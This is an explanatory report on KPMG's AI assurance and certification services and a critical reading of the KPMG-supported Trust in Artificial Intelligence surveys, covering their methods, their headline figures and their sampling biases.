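# KPMG's AI assurance services and its Trust in Artificial Intelligence surveys

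## What does KPMG offer when it offers AI assurance?

KPMG is one of the Big Four, the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, along with Deloitte, EY and PwC. It is a network of legally separate national firms, called member firms, which audit companies' accounts, handle tax and advise businesses and governments. The member firms have more than 276,000 people in 138 countries and territories, according to KPMG (2026). KPMG International, an English company, coordinates the network and has no clients of its own. A service, certificate or accreditation belongs to one member firm, so a customer can infer little from it about the others.

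Several KPMG member firms now sell AI assurance. They examine another organisation's AI system, or how the organisation governs it, and report their findings to the people who rely on them. KPMG also supports a series of university-led surveys on public trust in AI, and quotes them when it sells these services.

### Advice, assurance and attestation

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. An adviser helps a client change something, while an assurance provider reports how things are, often for someone who cannot check in person. For example, a consultant gives advice by telling a company to check its chatbot every month, and gives assurance by reporting that the company did so in eleven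 months out of twelve.

Attestation is the most formal type of AI assurance. An independent practitioner, usually an accounting firm, gives a written conclusion on whether a subject, such as a company's controls over its chatbot during 2026, meets stated criteria. The criteria must exist before the work starts, and the intended readers must be able to see them. To gather evidence, the practitioner inspects documents, interviews staff, samples records and repeats some of the company's checks. The conclusion goes to these readers, who may be customers, investors or regulators.

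Accountants already have rules for such reports. KPMG's *Reimagining Controls Assurance with AI* (2026) covers the main ones, including the British version of ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, and SOC 2, an American type of report on how a service company protects systems and data. A "Type 1" report covers the design of controls on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner giving "reasonable" assurance states that the subject meets the criteria. With "limited" assurance, the practitioner states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. No report can be more demanding than its criteria, so the first question about any AI attestation is where its criteria came from.

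### The Trusted AI framework

KPMG says it offers its Trusted AI framework, a set of principles and controls that it applies to itself and sells to clients. The framework has ten principles, which KPMG calls pillars: fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability, data integrity, reliability, security, safety, privacy and sustainability. The pillars sit under three broader commitments, to be values-led, human-centric and trustworthy.

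Sources differ on the framework's age. *Trusted AI services*, from KPMG's UK firm, dates it to 2017 and says it has more than 150 controls. ITPro's *KPMG International appoints AI chief amid AI framework launch* presented the ten pillars as new when KPMG International appointed David Rowlands to the new post of global head of AI. The 2017 framework was presumably an earlier version. The list of pillars also varies. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a brochure from KPMG's Swiss firm, has ten items under the framework's name, but replaces fairness, safety, reliability and data integrity with human oversight, inclusiveness, technical robustness and ethical alignment.

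A principle has to be turned into specific controls before anyone can test it. KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026), a guide for risk and compliance staff, describes how to do this. The user starts from a pillar, picks the risks under it that apply, and then chooses controls against those risks. Under accountability, for example, KPMG lists the risk that an AI system's performance erodes over time because nobody monitors it. A control against that risk might require the system's owner to compare its predictions with what happened every month, and to suspend the system if the error rate passes 5 per cent (the wording is an illustration, not KPMG's). A tester could then pick four months, ask for the comparisons, recalculate the error rates from the raw data and check what the owner did in any month above the limit. The control can fail in its operation, for example if the owner skipped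 a month, or in its design, if a 5 per cent limit is far too loose for the system's use.

Some of the definitions would be hard to test against. The guide defines security and safety in identical words, as robust practices against "bad actors, misinformation, or adverse events", although a system can be secure against intruders and still give dangerous advice. The risks listed under each pillar do separate the two. KPMG describes the whole inventory as initial and illustrative, and does not expect every organisation to adopt every control. That is sensible for a guide, but it means that two companies can both pass an assessment "against the Trusted AI framework" after facing quite different tests.

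*Drive organizational value with confidence* (2026) maps the controls of KPMG's US firm to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, Microsoft's Responsible AI principles and the European Union's AI Act.

### What the services examine, and for whom

KPMG AI Trust, which the US firm launched in May 2025, is the broadest of the packages. According to Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services*, it combines the Trusted AI framework with the AI Control Tower, a product of the business-software company ServiceNow. SecurityBrief listed an intake step that sorts proposed AI uses by risk, a central inventory, validation before launch, and an ongoing check of which regulations apply. These are tools for running an AI programme, and their output goes to the client's own managers. KPMG's *Deploying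 trusted and ethical AI at an enterprise level* (2025) divides AI Trust into eight services, of which AI assurance is one. The others include governance, security, help with regulation and "system cards", short documents that record what an AI system does, how well it performs and what could go wrong. Some of the software comes from Cranium, an AI security company that KPMG developed and spun out, according to the firm's *AI Trust services*.

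In September 2025 the US firm added a set of services closer to assurance in the strict sense, which Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, described one by one:

- Risk assessments and control testing look at a model's risks and at whether the controls around it are well designed and work. KPMG adds hands-on statistical tests of the system's performance.
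- Model validation examines the model itself: its accuracy, its assumptions and its compliance with regulation.
- Real-time systems assessments are narrower than the name suggests. KPMG examines new or updated systems for changes that affect a company's controls over financial reporting, which makes them of interest mainly to finance departments and auditors.
- Attestation gives formal, independent assurance against a defined standard.

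KPMG expects boards, audit committees and the managers who run the systems to use the results. Only attestation is meant for outsiders. For attestation, KPMG named SOC, FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services), SWIFT (the bank messaging network) and HITRUST (which began with health data), "and more". All four standards grew out of controls over data, systems and financial reporting. An AI product can meet the traditional version of any of them and still give bad answers.

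KPMG's Singapore firm opened a Trusted AI Centre of Excellence in May 2026, with support from the country's Economic Development Board (EDB), and introduced an assessment called Trusted AI Assurance. TechNode Global listed finance, healthcare, logistics, manufacturing and government among the first sectors. EDB's *Trusted AI Assurance* divides the assessment into four domains: governance, AI systems, regulatory compliance and security. For systems, the assessors look at documentation, recorded risks, the data behind the model and how the system fits into daily work. For compliance, they can check whether a system would meet the rules of a market the client wants to enter, such as the EU. The results go to the client's leadership. Fintech News Singapore reported that KPMG stressed this is an independent assessment, not a certification exercise. According to EDB, it comes with consultancy from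 KPMG or a partner.

KPMG's UK and Australian firms use "AI assurance" to describe different services. KPMG's *Building confidence in your AI assurance journey* describes assurance in the ordinary sense, in which the UK firm's controls assurance team provides independent assurance that clients can show to their own customers. KPMG's *Helping organisations build confidence in AI* lists control testing among the Australian firm's AI assurance services, but it also includes strategy, business cases and the design of operating models, which are advice. A buyer has to read the engagement letter to know whether the firm is offering assurance or advice.

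### One model, three engagements: an illustration

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The bank and all the figures here are invented.

The bank might first buy advice. The consultants find out where the bank uses the model in its lending process, rate the model as high-risk, draft a policy and propose controls, such as a quarterly check of error rates by age group. The bank's managers are free to ignore these recommendations.

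Validation tests the model itself. The testers run it on the applications for 20,000 loans that the bank made before it had the model, because they already know which of those borrowers repaid. Among the borrowers who repaid, the model would have rejected 19 per cent of those under 25 and 8 per cent of those aged 25 or over. The testers report this to the bank's risk team, which has to decide what to do about it.

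Then a pension fund offers to buy some of the bank's loans and wants assurance about how the bank made them. The bank's management states in writing that it measured error rates by age in every quarter of the year, took the results to its credit committee, and approved every change to the model before it went live. A practitioner uses those commitments as criteria, reads the four quarterly reports and the committee's minutes, and traces a sample of changes back to their approvals. The practitioner concludes that the statement is fair, and the pension fund receives a clean attestation.

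The figure is still 19 per cent. The committee reviewed it every quarter, minuted it and accepted it, which was all the criteria required. If the criteria had included a ceiling, such as a rule that no group's error rate may exceed one and a half times another's, the same facts would have led to an adverse conclusion. The example also shows why independence matters. A firm that designed the quarterly check and later attested to it would be assessing its own work, and KPMG warns in its brochures that some services may not be available to its audit clients.

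### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its AI. Certification is voluntary, and ISO does not provide it. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025) explains that independent certification bodies do, and that national accreditation bodies may accredit them.

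KPMG's Swiss brochure describes the audit process. The organisation first defines which AI systems, offices and laws are in scope. It assesses the risks and the likely effects on people, and links each risk to a control objective in the Statement of Applicability. In stage one, the auditors read the documentation. In stage two, they interview staff and system owners, check that the controls work in practice, and review monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. The organisation corrects any shortcomings and receives a three-year certificate, with annual surveillance audits.

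The auditors examine live systems to check whether the organisation follows its own process. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups. Separate technical reports cover methods for measuring bias and the robustness of neural networks, and the brochure describes these reports as useful but not mandatory for certification. KPMG Switzerland sells model validation as a separate service, with outside partners such as the testing company LatticeFlow. Depending on their access, the testers examine the model's internals (white-box testing), work with partial knowledge of them (grey-box), or feed the model inputs and study the outputs (black-box).

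The brochure's claim that the standard "ensures compliance with regulatory requirements" is overstated. The same firm's factsheet says that the standard does not replace laws or regulations.

In August 2026 KPMG's US firm obtained a different certificate, AIUC-1, for aIQ Capture, an AI agent it had developed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, runs the scheme. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it invent facts and to hijack it with hidden instructions. CFO Dive, citing KPMG's US Trusted AI leader Aisha Tahirkheli, reported that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. A customer may well want this kind of evidence about a product as well as the evidence ISO/IEC 42001 gives about the organisation behind it.

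### Holders, helpers and issuers

KPMG's publicity mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in three contexts that are easy to confuse. Some member firms hold the certificate, some help clients get it, and one describes itself as accredited to issue it.

In October 2024, BSI (2024), the British standards body, announced that KPMG's Australian firm was the first organisation it had certified to the standard. The US firm followed in November 2025 (KPMG, 2025). In December, KPMG (2025) announced that KPMG International was also certified and named Australia, Spain, India and the US as the member firms that already had certificates. Canada joined them in August 2026 (KPMG, 2026). Schellman Compliance, an outside company, certified the American, Canadian and international entities. A certificate's scope can be narrow. The Indian one is for the offices in Gurugram and Noida, according to SGS's *KPMG in India receives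 ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management* (2025).

Helping clients work towards the ISO certificate is a consulting service. The US firm advertises a "patent-pending methodology" for it, and the Australian consulting arm has a factsheet on it, *Trusted AI ISO Certification*.

KPMG's Swiss firm calls itself an accredited certification body and describes how it issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It runs two bodies accredited by the Swiss accreditation service, one for management systems and one for products. KPMG's *Zertifizierungsstellen Schweiz* lists the standards covered by the accreditation, which include the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 42001. The list may be out of date, so a client who needs an accredited certificate should ask for the current scope. The Swiss firm also offers gap analysis and helps design management systems for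 organisations seeking certification, which could create a conflict of interest.

### KPMG in the UK market

The UK government report *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024) estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, employ 12,572 people and contribute about £1.01 billion to the economy in gross value added. Of these, 84 specialise in assurance, up from 17 in a government study the year before. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms and 33 use AI and assure it in-house. Three in five suppliers are small or medium-sized.

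KPMG would presumably count as a diversified firm, which would put it in a large group with a small workforce. Specialists and developers employ 96 per cent of the people in the market, which leaves some 500 for the other 215 firms. That looks low for a group that includes the Big Four, so the estimate probably deserves some caution, but it is still the latest count. In September 2026, *One year on*, by the British technology trade association techUK, was still using the 2024 market figures. A newer UK government survey, *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, records growth from 66 to 111 providers, but it covers AI security, a related market.

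In 2024 DSIT estimated that the AI assurance market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent pace. Ten months later the department's roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption are reduced. Consultancy.uk's *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025) described an "arms race" among the Big Four, and City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools to tap in on client concerns* relayed a Financial Times report that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch services.

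DSIT said in the roadmap that the quality of the AI assurance goods and services on sale is "currently unclear". Technical standards are still underdeveloped, people with the right mix of skills are scarce, and clients often refuse to give assurance providers the information they need. The department considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but judged that the market was not mature enough for either and chose to build a profession first. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

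The AI Assurance Consortium followed in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) sets out the consortium's work for its first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that providers need from clients. By September all three were under way but unfinished. Meanwhile, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, took charge of a new Centre for AI Measurement, which it describes as a cornerstone of the innovation fund. Accreditation has also advanced a little. When the roadmap appeared, the UK's national accreditation service had only a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001. By November 2025 it had accredited BSI to certify against the standard, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

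For now, British buyers cannot look up an AI auditor's licence as they might an accountant's. This probably favours KPMG, which has one of the most familiar brands in the market. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark when judging a technology.

### Who tests the models

AI assurance services vary in how deeply they test a system, and a familiar brand doesn't indicate the depth. DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a review by a forum of British regulators, sorts these services into governance, empirical and technical assessments. DSIT's market study similarly separates advisory and procedural services from technical tools for assessing AI systems. The depth of testing depends largely on what the assessor can access. A governance review can be done with documents alone, while a full technical test may need the training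 data, the model's parameters and a secure place to run it.

Companies such as LatticeFlow and Advai specialize in technical testing. Advai, a British company, attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. BSI also tests algorithms and datasets. The British government's AI Security Institute studies the security risks of the most advanced AI, which is narrower than assurance across the whole economy. KPMG's statistical tests and model validation overlap with what these organizations do, though in Switzerland KPMG relies on a partner for part of the work.

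KPMG's service descriptions cover AI that companies have built or bought for their own use, such as a lender's scoring model or a customer-service agent. None describes KPMG testing a frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, and many of those products run on them. Validating a client's product can show how the underlying model behaves in that setting, but it would not evaluate the frontier model as a whole, and KPMG does not sell it as doing so.

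## What have the Trust in Artificial Intelligence surveys found?

KPMG has supported four surveys of how much people trust AI, with data from 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024–25. Nicole Gillespie, who holds the Chair in Trust at Melbourne Business School, and Steve Lockey worked on all of them, first at the University of Queensland and later at the University of Melbourne. The respondents belong to research panels, whose members have agreed to answer questionnaires. Many of the best-known figures from the surveys depend on which answers the researchers added together.

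### Four surveys

The first survey covered only Australia. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) questioned 2,575 adults in June and July 2020. Of these, 31 per cent were willing to trust AI in general, 39 per cent were unwilling and 30 per cent were neither. When asked about AI in a specific application, such as policing or financial investment, 27 per cent were willing to trust it.

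In 2021 the team surveyed more than 6,000 people in Australia, Canada, Germany, the UK and the US. According to the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 72 per cent of them did not trust AI, but that figure includes people who were undecided.

The third survey took place in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and covered 17 countries, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the same title as the first report. They found that 61 per cent of people were either ambivalent about trusting AI or unwilling to trust it.

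The latest survey is by far the largest. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents in each country. They found that 46 per cent were willing to trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues still presented this as their current study in June 2026, and no fifth survey appears to have come out since, so by December 2026 the newest answers were about two years old.

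The shares of people willing to trust AI in the four surveys were 31, 28, 39 and 46 per cent. The choice of countries probably accounts for most of the rise, because the later surveys added places where trust is high, such as India and then Nigeria. In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, trust fell. Australia is the only country in all four surveys. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *The Australian Story* that 36 per cent of people there were willing to trust AI in the latest survey. That is a little above the 2020 figures, but the team had changed the list of applications in between.

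### Willing to trust, and worth trusting

The researchers measure trust in two ways. The first, willingness to trust, combines reliance, which is readiness to act on an AI system's output, with information sharing, which is readiness to give the system data. A person may be willing to do one but not the other, such as someone who follows a navigation app's directions every day but refuses to let it store their movements. The second, perceived trustworthiness, is based on whether respondents agree with statements about the technical ability of AI systems, such as whether their output is accurate, and about whether they are safe and ethical to use.

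Respondents rated their willingness by choosing one of seven answers, from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. Gillespie and colleagues count the top three answers as willing, so the 46 per cent includes people who were only "somewhat willing". Another 19 per cent chose the middle answer, and 35 per cent chose one of the three unwilling answers.

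The report's headline is that 54 per cent of people are "wary" of trusting AI, which combines the 35 per cent who are unwilling to trust it with the 19 per cent who are neutral. That is defensible if "wary" includes neutral people. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, a University of Melbourne press release, says more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI". This is wrong, because the survey found that willing people outnumber unwilling people by 11 percentage points. On a scale from one to seven, where 4 is the midpoint, the average answers for different kinds of AI lie between 3.9 and 4.3. The average respondent is therefore close to neutral, and a headline about widespread distrust fits the data no better than one about widespread trust.

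More people think AI is trustworthy (58 per cent) than are willing to trust it (46 per cent). The 58 per cent, too, includes people who only "somewhat agree". It is the average of two results, 65 per cent for technical ability and 52 per cent for safe and ethical use. Ability scored higher in every country. In Finland, for example, half of respondents thought that AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third thought they were safe and secure.

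### "Two in three use it, and most accept it"

Two other headline figures need the same unpacking. According to Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of people use AI intentionally "on a regular basis" for personal, work or study purposes. The figure counts anyone who uses it at least "every few months":

| How often people intentionally use AI | Share of respondents (%) | Counted as regular use? |
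|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | No |
| A few times a year | 14 | No |
| Every few months | 15 | Yes |
| Monthly | 13 | Yes |
| Weekly | 17 | Yes |
| Daily | 21 | Yes |

The line between regular users and everybody else falls between using AI every few months and using it a few times a year, two answers that are hard to tell apart. With a stricter cut-off, the share of regular users would be 51 per cent at once a month and 38 per cent at once a week.

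The report also states that 72 per cent of people accept the use of AI. This figure combines the 33 per cent who accept it "highly" or "completely" with the 39 per cent who accept it "moderately". The remaining 28 per cent accept it "slightly" or "not at all".

Many people have mixed feelings about AI. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents reported at least moderate optimism and 61 per cent reported at least moderate worry. These figures add up to 129 per cent, so at least 29 per cent must have felt both. Forty-two per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, 32 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and 26 per cent thought the two were balanced.

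### Which AI, and where

Because "AI" can mean a chatbot or a cancer scan, Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one of four descriptions of AI. Differences between the groups should therefore reflect the descriptions and not the people. Of those asked about healthcare AI, 52 per cent were willing to trust it, compared with 45 per cent for AI in general, 44 per cent for generative AI and 42 per cent for AI for human resources. Healthcare AI was the most trusted in 42 of the 47 countries.

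However, the descriptions told respondents that doctors use healthcare AI to inform their decisions, and that human resources AI helps managers decide on hiring and promotion and predicts who is likely to quit. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore reflect how people feel about doctors and managers. The researchers suggest that trust in medical professionals helps explain the healthcare result.

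Differences between countries are far larger, with the share of people willing to trust AI ranging from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria. Gillespie and colleagues sort the countries into advanced and emerging economies using the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts Poland, Hungary and Romania as emerging. In advanced economies 39 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, against 57 per cent in emerging economies. Regular use (58 against 80 per cent) and acceptance (65 against 84 per cent) show similar gaps. Exceptions include the advanced economies of Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore, where more than half of people were willing to trust AI, and Poland, where only 41 per cent were.

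Concern about negative outcomes from AI was almost the same in advanced economies (79 per cent) and emerging ones (78 per cent). The gap in benefits was wider, with 82 per cent of people in emerging economies having experienced or observed them, compared with 65 per cent in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI fills gaps where services such as healthcare are scarce, which is plausible, but the researchers did not test it in the survey. An online panel may well miss more of the population in Nigeria than in Norway, though the researchers did check that the differences remain after allowing for age and education.

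The survey sampled about a thousand people in each country, regardless of population. The global figure of 46 per cent is therefore close to a simple average of the country figures, with Estonia counting as much as India.

### What people want from the law

Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 per cent of people agreed that AI needs regulation, 17 per cent thought it did not and 13 per cent were unsure. India was the only country where fewer than half (48 per cent) agreed. Several kinds of regulation had majority support. International law had the most, at 76 per cent, but 65 per cent also wanted regulation by the industry that develops or uses AI, and 64 per cent wanted a dedicated, independent regulator.

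In 2020 Lockey and colleagues reported that 96 per cent of Australians expected AI to be regulated. Their survey gave people a list of possible regulators to tick and an option saying regulation was not needed, which 4 per cent chose. The latest survey asked people whether they agreed that regulation was necessary, and the Australian figure was 77 per cent. Australian support for regulation may have fallen, but the change of question could easily account for the drop.

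Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that existing regulation is falling short of public expectations, since only 43 per cent of people find it sufficient. However, these people were the largest group, as 38 per cent thought current safeguards inadequate and 19 per cent were neutral. The dissatisfied were a plurality in advanced economies, where 37 per cent found the rules adequate, compared with 55 per cent in emerging economies.

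83 per cent of respondents were also not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Many answers about whether the rules are adequate must therefore reflect a general sense of being protected or unprotected. Those answers are useful to a government, but they are weak evidence about the rules themselves.

### Less trust in 2024 than in 2022

Gillespie and colleagues put some questions in the same words in 2022 and 2024, which allows a comparison across the 17 countries that took part both times:

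| Average across 17 countries | 2022 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63 | 56 |
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52 | 43 |
| Worried about AI | 49 | 62 |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 50 | 41 |

The second row covers only reliance, not information sharing. That may be one reason it starts at 52 per cent in 2022, whereas the main result of the 2023 report implies that only 39 per cent of people were willing to trust AI.

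The perceived trustworthiness of AI fell in 13 of the 17 countries and willingness to rely on it fell in 12, while worry about it rose in 15. Japan had one of the steepest falls in willingness to rely on AI, from 43 to 21 per cent. In Brazil, the share of people who were worried rose from 49 to 75 per cent. South Korea was the only country where people became more excited about AI.

Percentages can make a change look bigger than it is, because a person who moves from "somewhat willing" to "neither" drops out of the count. The average answers fell modestly on the seven-point scale, from 4.3 to 4.0 for reliance and from 4.8 to 4.6 for trustworthiness. Average worry rose more, from 2.4 to 3.0 on a scale with only five points.

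Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust fell while use grew because people who tried generative AI met its errors and became more careful about relying on it. This would be a healthy development. But the two surveys questioned different people, so nobody can tell whether the people who took up AI are the ones who lost trust in it. In the 2024 data, people who trust AI more also use it more. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since frequent users could have started with more trust, but it shows that the fall need not have come from users. News coverage of AI also changed a great deal between the surveys, and could have worried people who never used a chatbot.

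### AI at work

Gillespie and colleagues found that 58 per cent of the 32,352 workers in the latest survey intentionally used AI in their jobs at least every few months, and 31 per cent at least weekly. As with the public, use was higher in emerging economies (72 per cent) than in advanced ones (49 per cent). In the 17 countries also surveyed two years earlier, the share of workers who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 per cent. Of those who used AI for work, 70 per cent used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer. Two in five workers said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

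The most widely quoted workplace findings are about misuse. Gillespie and colleagues asked workers and students who use AI how often they had done various things, from "never" through "rarely" and "sometimes" to "very often". The report's headline figures count everyone who did not answer "never", so they can include people who did something only once. The table shows these figures separately from the share who did it at least "sometimes".

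| Among people who use AI for work or study (%) | Workers, ever | Workers, at least sometimes | Students, ever | Students, at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66 | 42 | 76 | 49 |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 56 | 31 | 65 | 39 |
| Broke policies or guidelines on AI | 44 | 31 | 59 | 39 |
| Concealed AI use or presented AI content as their own (range over two questions) | 55–61 | 39–42 | 64–75 | 45–56 |
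| Put in less effort because they could rely on AI | 72 | 51 | 81 | 60 |

Among workers who use AI in their jobs, 44 per cent have ever broken a policy, and nearly a third do so at least sometimes. At least sometimes, 34 per cent put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool. Since 27 per cent of all workers never use AI in their jobs, those who have ever broken a policy make up about 32 per cent of all workers.

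Gillespie and colleagues use the opposite kind of cut-off for good behaviour. They report that only about half of workers "regularly" engage critically with AI, for example by verifying its output. They count workers who do so "most of the time" or "always", but not those who do so "sometimes". Between 4 and 7 per cent never do these things, depending on the question. Somebody who checks most answers but occasionally accepts one unchecked would count as both a critical user and a complacent one. Both results are accurate, but each makes workers look more careless than it would with the other's cut-off.

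Improper use, such as uploading company information, was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67 per cent) or had a policy on it (56 per cent), and less common where there was no policy (33 per cent). The researchers infer that bans may be ineffective. The same pattern could also arise because workers without a policy have no policy to break, or because employers write policies when their staff already use AI heavily.

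Among workers with some AI training or education, 63 per cent reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46 per cent of those without. The difference persisted after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI, although it was small in statistical terms. The trained workers were also more likely to engage critically most of the time (53 against 40 per cent). Training may make people more confident as well as more careful, or trained people may recognise their own misuse and so report more of it.

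Workers see benefits as well. In organisations that use AI, 67 per cent of workers said it had increased efficiency and 58 per cent said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions. These figures include those who saw only a slight improvement. The effect on workload was less clear, with 40 per cent reporting a reduction and 26 per cent an increase.

### Students

The student results come from 2,499 people, about 53 per country, which is too few to compare countries. Around two thirds were at university, and most of the others were in vocational training or secondary school. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the students used AI in their studies at least every few months and about half used it weekly or daily.

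Students reported more misuse than workers on every line of the table. They were also more dependent on AI. Among students who used it, 77 per cent had at some time felt unable to complete their coursework without it, and 53 per cent felt this at least sometimes. Some of the apparent misconduct may be confusion about the rules. A quarter of students did not know whether their school or university had a policy on generative AI, and 73 per cent of the students who used AI had at some point done so without knowing whether it was allowed.

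Students were split almost evenly on whether AI use in education had reduced critical thinking (36 per cent) or increased it (37 per cent). These are students' impressions of their own education, and the survey did not test how well they could reason with or without AI.

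## How far can the survey findings be relied on?

### Who made the surveys, and who paid

Nicole Gillespie trained as an organisational psychologist and had published on trust for more than a decade before the first AI survey, much of it on how organisations regain trust after a scandal. The surveys grew out of a partnership with KPMG. UQ Business School, part of the University of Queensland, set up a Chair in Organisational Trust with KPMG's Australian firm. Gillespie was its first holder and began a project on trust in the digital age as part of the partnership. Her title was "KPMG Chair in Organizational Trust", according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Nicole Gillespie*. Her later chair at the University of Melbourne does not carry the firm's name, but the university's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie* describes KPMG Australia as the industry partner in her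 research programme.

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the 2025 report. The report's 18-member advisory group included David Rowlands, KPMG International's global head of AI, and Sam Gloede, its Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader. The last page lists both as KPMG's contacts for readers. People with a commercial interest in the Trusted AI framework therefore had a chance to comment on the research and then represented it to the public.

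Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting, and that it stayed independent of its advisers, some of whom were academics. There are reasons to believe them. Gillespie and her collaborators have won more than $12 million from government research councils and industry, according to Melbourne Business School's *Nicole Gillespie*, so she doesn't depend on a single sponsor. The report also includes results that KPMG probably wouldn't have asked for, such as independent third-party assurance coming last in a list of eight safeguards. And the team published the report under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it non-commercially. Outsiders can check the tables against the text, which is worth doing, but they would need the individual answers to rerun the statistics.

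A sponsor can influence research by helping to choose the questions, even without changing the results. The latest survey covers governance, staff training, international standards and independent assurance. Gillespie and colleagues advise organisations to invest in all four, and KPMG sells help with most of them. A government sponsor might well have chosen the same topics, but the choice of topics still deserves more suspicion than the percentages.

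### Who answered

Dynata, which recruits people for online surveys, supplied the respondents. Gillespie and colleagues matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, and removed people who rushed through the survey or failed attention checks. They did not match the samples on education, and 51 per cent of respondents had been to university.

In most advanced economies the share of graduates came out about right. In emerging economies it was often far too high, as the authors acknowledge:

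| Country | University-educated respondents (%) | Willing to trust AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 87 | 76 |
| Egypt | 82 | 71 |
| United Arab Emirates | 82 | 65 |
| Nigeria | 78 | 79 |
| China | 76 | 68 |
| Saudi Arabia | 74 | 62 |
| South Africa | 46 | 62 |
| Australia | 44 | 36 |
| Finland | 35 | 25 |

The six countries that rank highest for trust in the survey also have the most graduates in their samples. Overall, 52 per cent of graduates were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent of other respondents, which allows a rough estimate of the bias. Suppose that 15 per cent of Indian adults have a degree (an illustrative figure) and that the gap in trust between graduates and others is the same in India as it is overall. Cutting the share of graduates in the Indian sample from 87 to 15 per cent would then lower India's result by 0.72 × 13, or about 9 points, to 67 per cent, which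 is still far above Finland's.

In a more careful check, Gillespie and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a statistical adjustment for age and education, and the pattern did not change. But an adjustment can only use the people who answered. The Indian sample's respondents without a degree, about 130 people, were all online and had joined a survey panel, so they probably have little in common with a farm worker who has never used the internet. The adjustment also left out income, which was more strongly associated with trust than education was. Among people who put themselves in the high-income group, 69 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 32 per cent in the low-income group.

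A smaller problem is that the Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were more urban than those countries' populations, and the samples from eight countries had too few people over 65. In Slovenia, people over 65 made up 11 per cent of the sample instead of 27.

Differences between countries in how readily people agree with questionnaire statements are probably not enough to explain the results. If they were, respondents in emerging economies should also have reported more concern about AI, but concern was practically the same in both groups of countries.

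### Comparisons with other surveys

Independent surveys suggest that the online panels attracted people who were unusually keen on AI, especially in poorer countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the US, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In India and several other emerging economies, its interviewers questioned people face to face, which can reach people who would never join an online panel. Only 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, according to The Living Library's summary of the results. In the KPMG-supported survey, 92 per cent of Indian respondents used AI at least every few months. The two samples are unlikely to represent the same population.

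The two surveys also rank countries differently. According to IT-Online, Japan had the highest share of people who had heard a lot about AI in Pew's survey, at 53 per cent. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, Japan had the lowest self-rated knowledge of AI of the 47 countries, and India had the highest. Such a complete reversal suggests that the surveys sampled different kinds of people, although hearing about AI is different from feeling well informed about it, and the Japanese respondents may have been modest.

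This affects the trust results because people who know more about AI tend to view it more favourably. In South Korea, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. Axios reported that heavy internet users were more enthusiastic and less-educated people were more concerned. An online panel full of graduates will therefore tend to overstate trust, especially where graduates are rare.

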